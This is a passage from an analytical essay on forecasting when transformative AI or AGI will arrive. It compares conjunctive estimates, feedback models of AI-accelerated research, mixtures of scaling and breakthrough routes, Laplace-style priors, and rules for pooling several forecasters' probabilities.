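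Moderate changes in each of the ten factors have a huge effect on the result. The factors average about 58%. If they averaged 75%, the result would be 5.6%, and if they averaged 90%, it would be 35%.

In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter addressed as Paul called the estimate "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to go right. Paul gave the example of five normally distributed quantities. Their sum has a 1/2 chance of being above its average, but requiring each quantity to be above its own average gives 1/32, because this ignores the cases where a high value makes up for a low one. Better algorithms can likewise make up for expensive chips, and a cleverer AI can do more with a clumsier robot. Paul also objected that AI able to do research would speed up all the remaining steps.

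The authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that some of their figures would have been far lower if they had been unconditional. They agreed that most wars would not prevent AGI by 2043. Their 70% figure for war was the chance that no war would delay AGI past that date. They were also forecasting an unusually demanding event, and would have given higher probabilities for AI that matched human intelligence or doubled the world economy.

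Paul answered that making the probabilities conditional did not help, because a war or a chip shortage is a delay, and delays should be added up. Suppose AGI needs 16 years of work, the deadline is 20 years away, and there are five possible setbacks, each with a 30% chance of happening and each adding three years. The project has four years to spare, so it can absorb one setback but not two, and its chance of meeting the deadline is 53%. A forecaster who requires that no setbacks happen would get 17%. One who asks whether each setback would cause a missed deadline by itself would get 100%, because none of them would. In principle a forecaster could get 53% from a chain of conditional probabilities, but only by tracking how much spare time is left at each step, which is hard to do by intuition.

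The paper's factors depend heavily on dates. It says that slow learning would hardly matter if AGI already existed, but would be a serious obstacle if AGI were developed in 2038, with only about four years left to train it for nearly every job. The paper also puts AGI's arrival, if it happens at all, near the end of the period, when there would be little time to make up for a delay caused by war. A forecaster who expects the algorithms ten years earlier should therefore raise the later factors as well. Simulating the dates, adding the delays and counting how many runs finish by 2043 is easier than adjusting each factor separately.

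Both sides agreed that they disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve itself. The evidence since then favours Paul, because METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. This makes 0.4% look far too low, although requiring cheap robots still justifies a lower probability than for AGI that works only on computers.

### When one stage speeds up the next

The simulation above draws each stage's duration independently of what AI could do when the stage began. That is a mistake if the systems built in one stage help researchers with the next.

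METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has perhaps the simplest version of this feedback. In the model, people work only on the research tasks that AI can't do, so as AI takes over more tasks, the same staff concentrate on fewer. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. At 90% it gets ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times. The model raises this multiple to a power, because extra labour has less effect when the amount of compute stays the same. If the power is one half, a value chosen here for illustration, research speeds up 1.4-fold, 3.2-fold and tenfold in these three cases. Faster research then automates more tasks. The model's date deserves less attention than its mechanism, because the model took only about 15 hours to build and write up.

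The AI Futures Project's model divides the process at the milestones defined earlier. Up to the Automated Coder (AC), AI takes over more and more of the programming. Between the AC and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), programming is no longer the obstacle, and progress depends mainly on computing power for experiments and on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. After the SAR, AI does all the research, and its abilities spread towards Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* who had talked it through with the team summarised the equations, which form a loop:

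1. Programming labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run.
2. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort.
3. Research effort makes AI software more efficient, though each gain is harder to find than the last.
4. More efficient software raises effective compute, which improves both programming and taste, and the loop begins again.

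Each input has diminishing returns. With the default settings, ten times as many programmers working in parallel contribute about three times as much as before, and ten times the computing power for experiments contributes about 4.5 times as much. Even with unlimited programming, a company would therefore still have to wait for its experiments to run.

Once AI does all the research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends partly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Let m be the number of times that taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If only taste improves, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get shorter when m is larger than β. Under Lifland's December 2025 median settings, each doubling took 20% longer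 than the last, but the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. Growth in computing power can keep progress accelerating for a while even when taste alone would not.

The estimates of taste are particularly shaky. The model's default was that a top researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much out of experiments as a median one. Extending the same curve to nine standard deviations gives a factor of about 50. As the commenter pointed out, nobody knows whether such a researcher would have ideas 50 times as good.

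A small example shows how feedback changes a forecast made of fixed durations. Suppose that at today's pace, reaching AC would take one year, reaching SAR three more and reaching TED-AI another four. Suppose also that research runs three times as fast after AC and ten times as fast after SAR. In the last column, a quarter of the work after AC can't be sped up, perhaps because it consists of long training runs.

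| | Fixed durations | With feedback | With feedback and a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now to AC | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| AC to SAR | 3 years | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| SAR to TED-AI | 4 years | 0.4 years | 1.3 years |
| Total | 8 years | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |

Feedback cuts the total time by more than two thirds, but the bottleneck reverses a quarter of that reduction. With the bottleneck, even infinitely fast research would take 2.75 years, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the work can't be sped up, as well as how fast the rest will go.

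Feedback also makes the stages run short or long together. Settings that let AI speed up research a great deal before programming is fully automated also tend to give a large speed-up afterwards. In the December 2025 model, doubling times shortened at least as sharply as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Drawing the length of each stage independently would miss this link and make the range of dates too narrow.

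Kokotajlo was not sure that the link works in this direction. If AC arrives late, companies will have far more computing power by then, so the remaining stages could go extremely fast. A late milestone would then be followed by a short wait for the next, which would narrow the range.

The speed-up from AI is already large enough to matter. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, the chance of such a large speed-up by then was under 4%. They stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In METR's formula with a power of one half, for example, labour on the remaining tasks would have to rise almost threefold to speed up research 1.7-fold.

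The forecasters think the model leaves out several bottlenecks, two of which could delay AC. The December model assumed training data would improve in step with algorithms, and Lifland moved his AC date later partly because the data might not keep up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Halstead adds that poor judgement or poor alignment (a failure to do what its developers intend) may keep AI from reaching AC, however well it programs. Progress after AC also depends on how long it takes to retrain a model. The December model assumed AI could benefit from a new algorithm without a new training run, and correcting this made very fast progress less likely.

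Even so, Lifland expects faster progress after AC than the model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and manufacturing chips and its effects on the wider economy. Halstead suspected that real research has sequential steps that nobody had thought to include, so he gave each simulation a 25% chance of needing at least six months to get from AC to TED-AI. To allow for AI's help with chips, he also capped that time at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations. These limits are guesses, and they apply to a milestone that leaves out physical work, so a forecast for a robot would also need to include time for collecting data and building hardware.

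## Allowing for the route to fail

Perez gave the prosaic route a 25% chance, the product of the chances for its three stages. The forecast also needs dates for the other 75%. If current methods fall short, AGI may still arrive, but the date will depend on when somebody has the missing ideas, and growth in computing power is a poor guide to that. The forecaster therefore draws a second distribution for the worlds where the route fails, and mixes it with the first. Widening the range for the prosaic route instead would blur a fairly definite estimate (2024 to 2037) with a very uncertain one.

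Because breakthroughs are hard to predict, Perez spread this second distribution evenly over the years to 2100, with the remainder later.

### Mixing the two routes

The formula for the mixture is

F(t) = w × F₁(t) + (1 − w) × F₂(t)

Here w is the chance that the prosaic route works, F₁(t) is the chance that AGI has arrived by date t if the route works, and F₂(t) is that chance if it doesn't. Perez's w is 0.25. The 15% beyond 2100 is a fifth of the remaining 75%, so F₂ reaches 80% at the start of 2100, rising in a straight line from zero in August 2020. Perez gave only three dates for F₁. The simplest curve through them spreads half the probability evenly from 2024 to 2029 and the other half evenly from 2029 to 2037.

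| By the start of | F₁ | F₂ | Prosaic share (0.25 × F₁) | Breakthrough share (0.75 × F₂) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 56% | 9% | 14% | 7% | 21% |
| 2037 | 100% | 16% | 25% | 12% | 37% |
| 2050 | 100% | 30% | 25% | 22% | 47% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 25% | 60% | 85% |

The total reaches 50% when the breakthrough route has contributed 25 of its 60 points. That takes 25/60 of the 79 years to 2100, or 33 years, so the combined median is about 2054.

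The median of the mixture depends on how much probability lies on each side of a date, so it can't be calculated from the medians of the two routes alone, which are 2029 and 2070. Averaging them with weights of 25% and 75% gives 2060, but the mixture's probability of arrival has already reached 55% by then, so its median must be earlier. If Perez had given the prosaic route 60%, the error would be much larger, because the average would be 2045 and the true median 2033.

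### The early peak

On this reconstruction, Perez's forecast assigns about 3.3 percentage points of probability to each year from 2024 to 2029, about 2.3 to each year from then to 2037, and only 0.8 to each later year. One reader of the LessWrong thread found the sharp peak "really suspicious". Perez replied that the peak followed from giving current methods a fairly high chance of leading to AGI, but only about 13 years to do so.

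Kokotajlo, who also took part, had a similar reason for an even sharper peak. He thought developers would build AGI soon if it needed less than five more orders of magnitude of computing power, and would have to wait for new ideas if it needed more than seven. Only a requirement between the two would lead to a long, expensive effort.

This argument supports the peak well, but it doesn't justify the sharp drop in 2037. Perez's window ends when models reach a certain size, and developers have since found ways to improve models without making them that large. A chip shortage or a slump in investment could also delay the agents' arrival even if the route works. Some of the 25% should therefore fall after 2037, which would lower the peak slightly and make the drop more gradual.

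A forecast of this shape should not be reported by its median alone. The ten years centred on Perez's median contain less than 8% of the probability, while the ten years from 2024 contain 28%. Someone who heard only "2054" would plan for the middle of the century and miss a better than one-in-three chance of arrival before 2037. The median is also unstable, because it lies on the flat part of the forecast, where a small change in probability corresponds to many years. Raising w from 25% to 40% moves the median from 2054 to 2037, but raising w further to 60% moves it only another four years, to 2033. It is more informative to report a 25% weight on a route with a median of 2029 and a 75% weight on one with a median of 2070.

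### Choosing another shape for the breakthrough route

An even spread of probability across the century implies an unrealistic pattern of research progress, even though it sounds neutral. If the prosaic route has failed, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1.0% in 2020. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2099, that chance has risen to 4.8%, because the same slice of probability is now a larger share of what remains. The chance then collapses when the century ends.

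Adam Gleave suggested that breakthroughs would become rarer as researchers used up the easy ones, so the probability should decline over time, perhaps exponentially. Perez agreed that this would be better than an even spread. If Perez's 80% chance by 2100 is kept, an exponential decline gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. This moves the median for the breakthrough route from 2070 to 2055 and the combined median from 2054 to 2041. Perez also noted that growth in funding and in the number of researchers would speed up progress.

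However, exponential decline doesn't fully capture Gleave's point. The yearly chance of success stays at 2% no matter how long researchers have failed, but years of failure should make a forecaster think the problem is hard.

Another participant used a rule that does allow for this. It gives a search a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, because an observer who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to be in the first half of the search or the second. More generally, after n years, the chance of success within the next m years is m ÷ (m + n). In 2020, n was 64, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. The rule therefore gave a 25% chance of success within about 21 years, 50% within 64 years and 75% within 192 years.

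Commenters pointed out that the rule always makes the next year the most likely one, although in 2020 there was plenty of evidence that AGI was not months away. For this reason, one participant who adopted the forecast moved some probability out of the first five years. Another commenter suggested counting research done instead of years passed. If the amount of research grows by 11% a year, the total doubles in under seven years, so the median wait falls from 64 years to less than seven.

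### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

The rule is closely related to Laplace's much older rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has never happened. Suppose AGI has the same unknown chance p of arriving each year, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset.

- The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1 ÷ (n + 1).
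- The chance of n + 1 failures is likewise 1 ÷ (n + 2).
- Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next year fails after n failures, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The chance of success is therefore 1 ÷ (n + 2).
- Multiplying the chances of failure for m years in a row gives (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

After 64 years without success, the chance of failing for another 16 years, until 2036, is 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then.

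Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from this result and shows why it is too high. Under the rule, the people at Dartmouth would have had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the length chosen for a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance within ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a correction for this dependence on trial length. As the trials get shorter, the forecast for a search already under way approaches m ÷ (m + n), the rule from the thread.

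Davidson's solution to both problems is to choose the chance of success on the first trial instead of accepting 50%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the idea with imaginary observations. Laplace's rule behaves as though the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is like having seen one success and 299 failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance on the next trial after n real failures is 1 ÷ (N + n), and the chance that the next m trials all fail is

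(N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting it to 300 gives a 363/379 chance that AGI does not arrive by 2036, so the chance that it does falls from 20% to about 4%. A forecaster can also change how much each failure lowers the probability by changing the number of imaginary successes. With ten instead of one, 100 failures lower a first-trial probability of 1/100 to 1/110 rather than 1/200.

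Davidson chose 1/300 by looking at comparable efforts. He listed 11 major technologies and scientific advances, which took a median of 75 years, but discounted them because a list of successes leaves out the failures. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. He considered all these comparisons weak and thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

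Instead of a calendar year, a trial can be a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, or a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more of these trials would take place by 2036. The central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% using calendar years, 8% using research and 15% using computing power. Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failure to build AGI so far, he arrived at a chance of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Low and high settings gave 1% and 18% by 2036. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

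The main objection is that the forecaster chooses the answer by choosing when the search began and what counts as a trial. The chances of AGI by 2036, with calendar years as trials, show how much the starting date can matter:

| Start of the search | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
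| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Davidson replies that the start date matters little if the first-trial probability is low, because someone who expected a long search learns little from a few decades of failure. The apparent exception in the last row comes from counting a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year today. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the figure for a first-trial probability of 1/300 rose from 0.22% to about 3%.

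That settles the question of the start reasonably well. The choice of trial is harder to defend, because it nearly quadruples the central estimate, and averaging three definitions only hides the disagreement. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method "useless" because nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI would be. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a spread of dates. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps instead, the yearly chances after a few decades were within a factor of two of those from his trial-based model.

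A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises a different objection, that technology improves, so later attempts should have a better chance than earlier ones. Counting trials by research or computing power only partly answers this objection, because it fits more attempts into each year but gives each one no better chance than the last. Davidson also deliberately left out evidence about how close AI already is. That makes 8% a weak forecast for AGI as a whole, but a useful check on the breakthrough route, where nobody knows how much work remains.

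Here are the four shapes side by side, starting from August 2020 and keeping Perez's prosaic route at 25%.

| Shape of the breakthrough route | By 2037 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Its own median | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 16% | 30% | 80% | 2070 | 2054 |
| Exponential decline | 28% | 45% | 80% | 2055 | 2041 |
| As long again, from 1956 | 20% | 31% | 55% | 2085 | 2053 |
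| Davidson's central estimate | 8% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | After 2100 |

The choice of shape changes the combined median by decades, although it doesn't affect the prosaic route. The chance of AGI by 2037 varies less, from 31% to 46%.

### How much to put on "never"

The combined median in the last row of the table is after 2100 because 60% of the probability falls after that year. Perez put 15% after 2100, which gives a median of 2054. The earlier figure of 5% would have given 2049.

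Some of this probability is for AGI being impossible or too hard. In Davidson's model, that part should grow as failures accumulate. If we start with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and a 1/300 probability of success on the first trial, the failures up to 2020 raise the 20% to only 23%. If the first-trial probability is 1/20, they raise it to 52%, because someone that optimistic should be very surprised that AGI hasn't arrived.

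The rest is for events that stop people from building it. Participants in the LessWrong thread mentioned a stable agreement to hold off, the collapse of civilisation, and human extinction from other causes. These could block the prosaic route as easily as the breakthrough route, so they don't belong only in F₂, where Perez put everything beyond 2100. A cleaner method is to set aside a probability s that something stops development for good, and multiply the whole mixture by 1 − s. If s is 10%, Perez's 37% by 2037 becomes 34%. (A forecaster who does this should take the same risks out of F₂, to avoid counting them twice.)

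### Who still expects to need new ideas

Many researchers still give the breakthrough route most of the weight, or did recently. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This agrees with Perez's 25%, but the survey came before most of the recent acceleration.

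Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several prominent researchers, including LeCun, who doubt that scaling is enough and have started companies to look for other approaches. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and the field is now back in an age of research. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The founders have a financial stake in these views, as do the executives who say scaling is enough.

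In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues more generally that scaling laws are observed patterns, not laws of nature, and that this one has already begun to fade. He is right that they are observed patterns, but the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are evidence against a fade, since they show pretraining loss falling faster than before.

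Sceptics most often point to continual learning as the missing ability, meaning the ability to learn new things without losing existing knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training a model on something new changes the parameters that hold its existing knowledge and can overwrite that knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore freeze the parameters before release. A new employee would improve after a day of corrections, but correcting a model all day doesn't change what it will do for the next customer.

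Models also need far more data than people do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. If an agent needs that much data for every kind of work, it will do badly at work that nobody has recorded.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out how defenders of scaling answer both points. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so wasteful training may not matter. A model might also learn a job without changing its parameters if its context window, the text it can consider at one time, could hold six months of experience. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his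 colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Even Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". A forecaster can therefore believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect AGI soon.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* quantifies that possibility with the as-long-again rule. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for an equally important idea is nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. Counting from modern deep learning in 2010 gives 16 and five years instead, and counting from 1956, as the participant in the thread did, would give a median of 70. But the shorter waits are for one big idea, and Perez expected to need several. If three ideas had to arrive in a row, each with a median wait of nine years, the median total wait would be more than 27 years.

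Astral Codex Ten also predicts little delay if scaling stalls, because companies could use the huge computing power they have already built to test proposals they already have. One reason to doubt this is that, by the post's account, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, and modern deep learning. But researchers then lacked the computing power to show that the idea worked, and today's researchers have it.

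The strongest reason to shorten the breakthrough route is that AI may help find the missing ideas. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing that poor learning would hold models back. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. But he now thinks they can automate AI research anyway, and that automated research will then close these gaps.

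If Patel is right, the two routes are no longer separate, because success at scaling makes the breakthroughs come sooner. Suppose that the missing ideas have a 2% chance of arriving each year from the start of 2027, which gives a median of 2061. If AI triples that chance from 2029, the median becomes 2040. An even spread to 2100 cannot represent this change. A forecaster who takes Patel's argument seriously should add a second hump to F₂ soon after the date when AI can do research. The hump should be broad, because a new idea about learning may need long training runs to test, even if an AI thinks of it quickly.

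## Combining several models and several forecasters

The formula that mixes Perez's two routes can also mix forecasts from different people or models. A forecaster who cannot tell which source is right gives each one a weight and takes the weighted average of their probabilities for each date. Another common rule sometimes gives a very different answer.

### Two rules for pooling probabilities

In the 2020 thread, Kokotajlo gave a 39% chance of AGI before 2030 and another participant gave 5%. The average of the two probabilities is 22%. The alternative is the geometric mean of odds:

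1. Turn each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p). This gives 0.639 for 39% and 0.053 for 5%.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root (or the nth root for n forecasters). This gives 0.183.
3. Divide the result by one plus itself to get back to a probability, here 15.5%.

To give forecasters different weights, raise each one's odds to the power of the weight before multiplying.

A reader of the thread used the 22% to design a bet. Kokotajlo would win $78 if AGI arrived before 2030 and lose $22 if it didn't. Each side could expect to gain $17 by its own probability. The average is therefore a fair price for a bet between two people who disagree, but it isn't necessarily the best estimate of the chance that AGI arrives before 2030.

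Averaging probabilities suits sources that rest on rival assumptions. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance and another 0.1% because they disagree about what AGI requires, and a forecaster thinks the two sets of assumptions are equally likely to be right. The overall chance is then about 45%. The geometric mean of odds would give about 9%, which is far too low if the first model has an even chance of being correct.

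The geometric mean works well when each forecaster has weighed everything they know, because it is sensitive to extreme probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another says 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1%. If the second expert says 1 in 100,000 instead, the result is about 0.1%. The plain average is about 5% in both cases, so it hardly reflects the difference between a doubtful expert and a nearly certain one. But with the geometric mean, a single careless 0% makes the result zero, whatever the other forecasters think.

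The rules also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose a result is twice as likely if AGI will arrive before 2030 as it is otherwise. It doubles each forecaster's odds, which raises 5% to 9.5% and 39% to 56%. With the geometric mean, the pooled forecast is 27% whether the forecasters update before or after pooling. With averaging, it is 33% if they update first and 36% if they pool first. The 36% is correct if one of the two forecasters has the right assumptions, because the result was more likely on Kokotajlo's view, so his forecast should get more weight. Someone who averages needs to revise the weights as evidence comes in, which few people remember to do.

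For the pair in the thread, 22% seems the better answer, because most of the gap between them came from one question about how AI works, and only one of them could be right about it. Kokotajlo extrapolated trends in computing power and language models. The other participant accepted that language models might reach human level within five years, but thought long-term planning would need separate breakthroughs.

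### Extremising

Both rules can give a probability that is too close to 50%. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that favours early arrival by 4 to 1. Each reports 80%. Someone who knew both pieces would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but either rule gives 80%. Extremising corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. In this example the right power is 2. If the two people had found the same piece of evidence, the right power would be 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

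| Rule applied to 5% and 39% | Chance of AGI before 2030 |
|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 22% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.5% |
| Geometric mean, extremised with a power of 1.5 | 7.3% |
| Geometric mean, extremised with a power of 2 | 3.3% |

The last result, 3%, is lower than either forecast. It would be right if both people had started from 50% and then found separate evidence against early arrival, strong in one case and weak in the other. But hardly anyone starts from 50% on a question like this. If both had started from 10%, one would have found evidence against early arrival and the other evidence for it, and combining their forecasts would give 23%. The combined forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting point, which neither person wrote down.

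Extremising a whole timeline leaves the median unchanged and moves the dates at other percentiles closer to it. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns a 10% chance of arrival by some early date into 3.6%, and a 90% chance by some late date into 96.4%. This is risky for AGI forecasts because the forecasters have mostly read the same papers.

### Combined forecasts in practice

| Combination | Sources | Weights | Result |
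|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong thread, September 2020 | Participants' forecasts of human-level AGI | Share of readers' votes | Median June 2047; about 30% by 2036; about 20% after 2100 |
| Epoch AI's review, models | Five quantitative models | Biological anchors 50%, semi-informative priors 28%, economic phase transitions 16%, insights 3%, brain emulation 3% | Median 2089; 27% by 2050 |
| Epoch AI's review, judgements | Five forecasts by people or groups | Samotsvety 40%, Metaculus 23%, Cotra 17%, Karnofsky 12%, survey of AI researchers 8% | Median 2045; 57% by 2050 |
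| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Extrapolations of time horizon, coding speedup and revenue to an Automated Coder (AC) | Set by each forecaster, with speedup highest | Medians November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, after adjustments |

The thread's weights are the hardest to defend, because people on a forum may vote for a clear explanation or a familiar name as much as for good judgement. But nobody had a history of correct AGI forecasts to use instead. One participant said that learning Kokotajlo was a superforecaster would bring their views closer, and he replied that he wasn't one.

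For its review, Epoch AI asked eight staff members to judge how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated (events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time). It averaged the models' probabilities because the models start from different assumptions, and combined the forecasters' probabilities using the geometric mean of odds because the forecasters had already taken everything into account. The review's Metaculus figure is from October 2022, so the review is now useful for its method rather than its predicted dates.

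Three of the models have not come up before. The insights model combines a guess at what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made with the assumption that the rest will come at a steady rate. The phase-transition model is based on how often the world economy has switched to a much faster mode of growth. The brain-emulation model estimates when researchers could scan a human brain and run it on a computer. This is in effect an estimate of how late AGI could be if every other approach failed, so the model's 3% weight seems about right.

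The mixture of models has a 10% date of 2032 and a 90% date of 3022, because some of the models put much of their probability centuries away. Staff members also weighted the models very differently. One gave biological anchors 83% and another gave them 14%. Applied to the published figures, the first set of weights gives a 41% chance of arrival by 2050 and 69% by 2100. The second gives 16% and 33%, so their medians fall on either side of 2100.

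Epoch AI warned that the choice of rule for combining forecasts matters even more than the weights. It matters less for arrival by 2050, where averaging the published figures gives 29% and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%. (The table gives a slightly different figure, 27%, because Epoch AI first fitted a smooth curve to each forecast.) Both rules give 57% for the five judgements, which are much closer together.

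The AI Futures Project's three forecasters each weighted three ways of estimating when AC will arrive. They trusted speedup most, mainly because its threshold is the clearest. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in February 2026, had likewise suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the threshold and that rough estimates of speedup would work better.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the results after each forecaster's own adjustments:

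| Forecaster | 10% date for AC | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland shared a model, a data set and an office culture. Their early dates were close, but the dates by which they gave a 90% chance of arrival were 40 years apart. For arrival by January 2030, Kokotajlo's forecast gives nearly 90%, Halstead's 60% and Lifland's 50%. These pool to 66% by averaging and 70% by the geometric mean, so the choice of pooling rule matters much less here than whose forecast the reader believes.

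### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. If they make the same mistakes, adding more people helps very little. For n forecasters of equal skill whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Fourteen forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters (14 ÷ (1 + 13 × 0.5)). A thousand forecasters with the same correlation would be equivalent to no more than two.

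The 14 people in the thread were not independent, so the pool contains fewer than 14 separate opinions. Kokotajlo called his reasoning basically similar to Perez's. Perez had taken the limits on scaling from Tim Dettmers, who also posted a forecast. Another participant was influenced mainly by other people's comments. It was sensible for each of them to draw on the others, since a forecaster who ignores good arguments will do worse, and one participant complained that the others weren't doing it enough.

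Epoch AI's review, which has one list of models and another of judgement-based forecasts, has the same problem. Cotra's personal forecast used the biological-anchors model with new inputs, and Karnofsky drew on several of the listed models. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters chosen partly for their results on Metaculus, which is also listed. Anyone who combined the models and the judgements into one figure would count the biological anchors at least three times. Epoch AI kept the two lists apart, treating the models as a starting point and the judgements as what people believe after considering everything.

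Today the shared source is usually METR. Naam points out that several famous charts predicting very fast progress use the same concept of time horizon and the same data. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their AC dates earlier by similar amounts, partly because of the same new METR measurements. In November a single METR report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project, Dwarkesh Patel and many others to revise their forecasts within days. These forecasters were mostly responding to the same report rather than separately discovering that AGI was closer.

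Zvi complains that much of this was people updating late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 a little under 50%, while the AI Futures Project thought it likely. His disagreement is some evidence that people weren't simply copying one another, but he was interpreting the same facts as they were.

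Forecasters can check how independent their pooled sources are by asking what single discovery would change all of them. If METR found a serious error in how it measures time horizons, a large share of the published forecasts would change together. Those forecasts should share a single weight, and a source the error would not affect, such as Naam's data on work inside OpenAI and Google, should get more weight than one source among many normally would.

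### Did three agreeing methods justify more confidence?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought the agreement between time horizon, speedup and revenue was some reason to be more confident about the AC date, so he made his forecast slightly narrower than the model's.

This has some merit, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied and so could not easily have steered the methods towards one answer. But the group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. It also disclosed one exception to its rule of not looking at results first: Lifland had seen the output of the simple speedup model before choosing his own speedup inputs.

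But all three methods use the same model to calculate how quickly AI will advance, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power, staff and automation. They differ in how they set the level of capability an AI must reach to count as an AC. If the shared assumptions are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. Halstead noted that some of the input data had not been updated since December, and that he now expected more spending on AI than the data implied.

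Suppose each of the three methods has a typical error of two years. If the errors were independent, the average of the three forecasts would have a typical error of 1.2 years. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, it would be 1.9 years, barely better than one method alone. With errors that correlated, agreement among the methods could justify being "slightly more confident" at most.

The close agreement is a little suspicious. The speedup method can give anything from 9 to 33 months, depending on which surveys and doubling time the forecaster believes. If three independent methods each had a typical error of a year, their dates would all fall within six months of one another only about 7% of the time. More likely, one person's general sense of the pace of progress influenced all the inputs, even without any explicit calculation.

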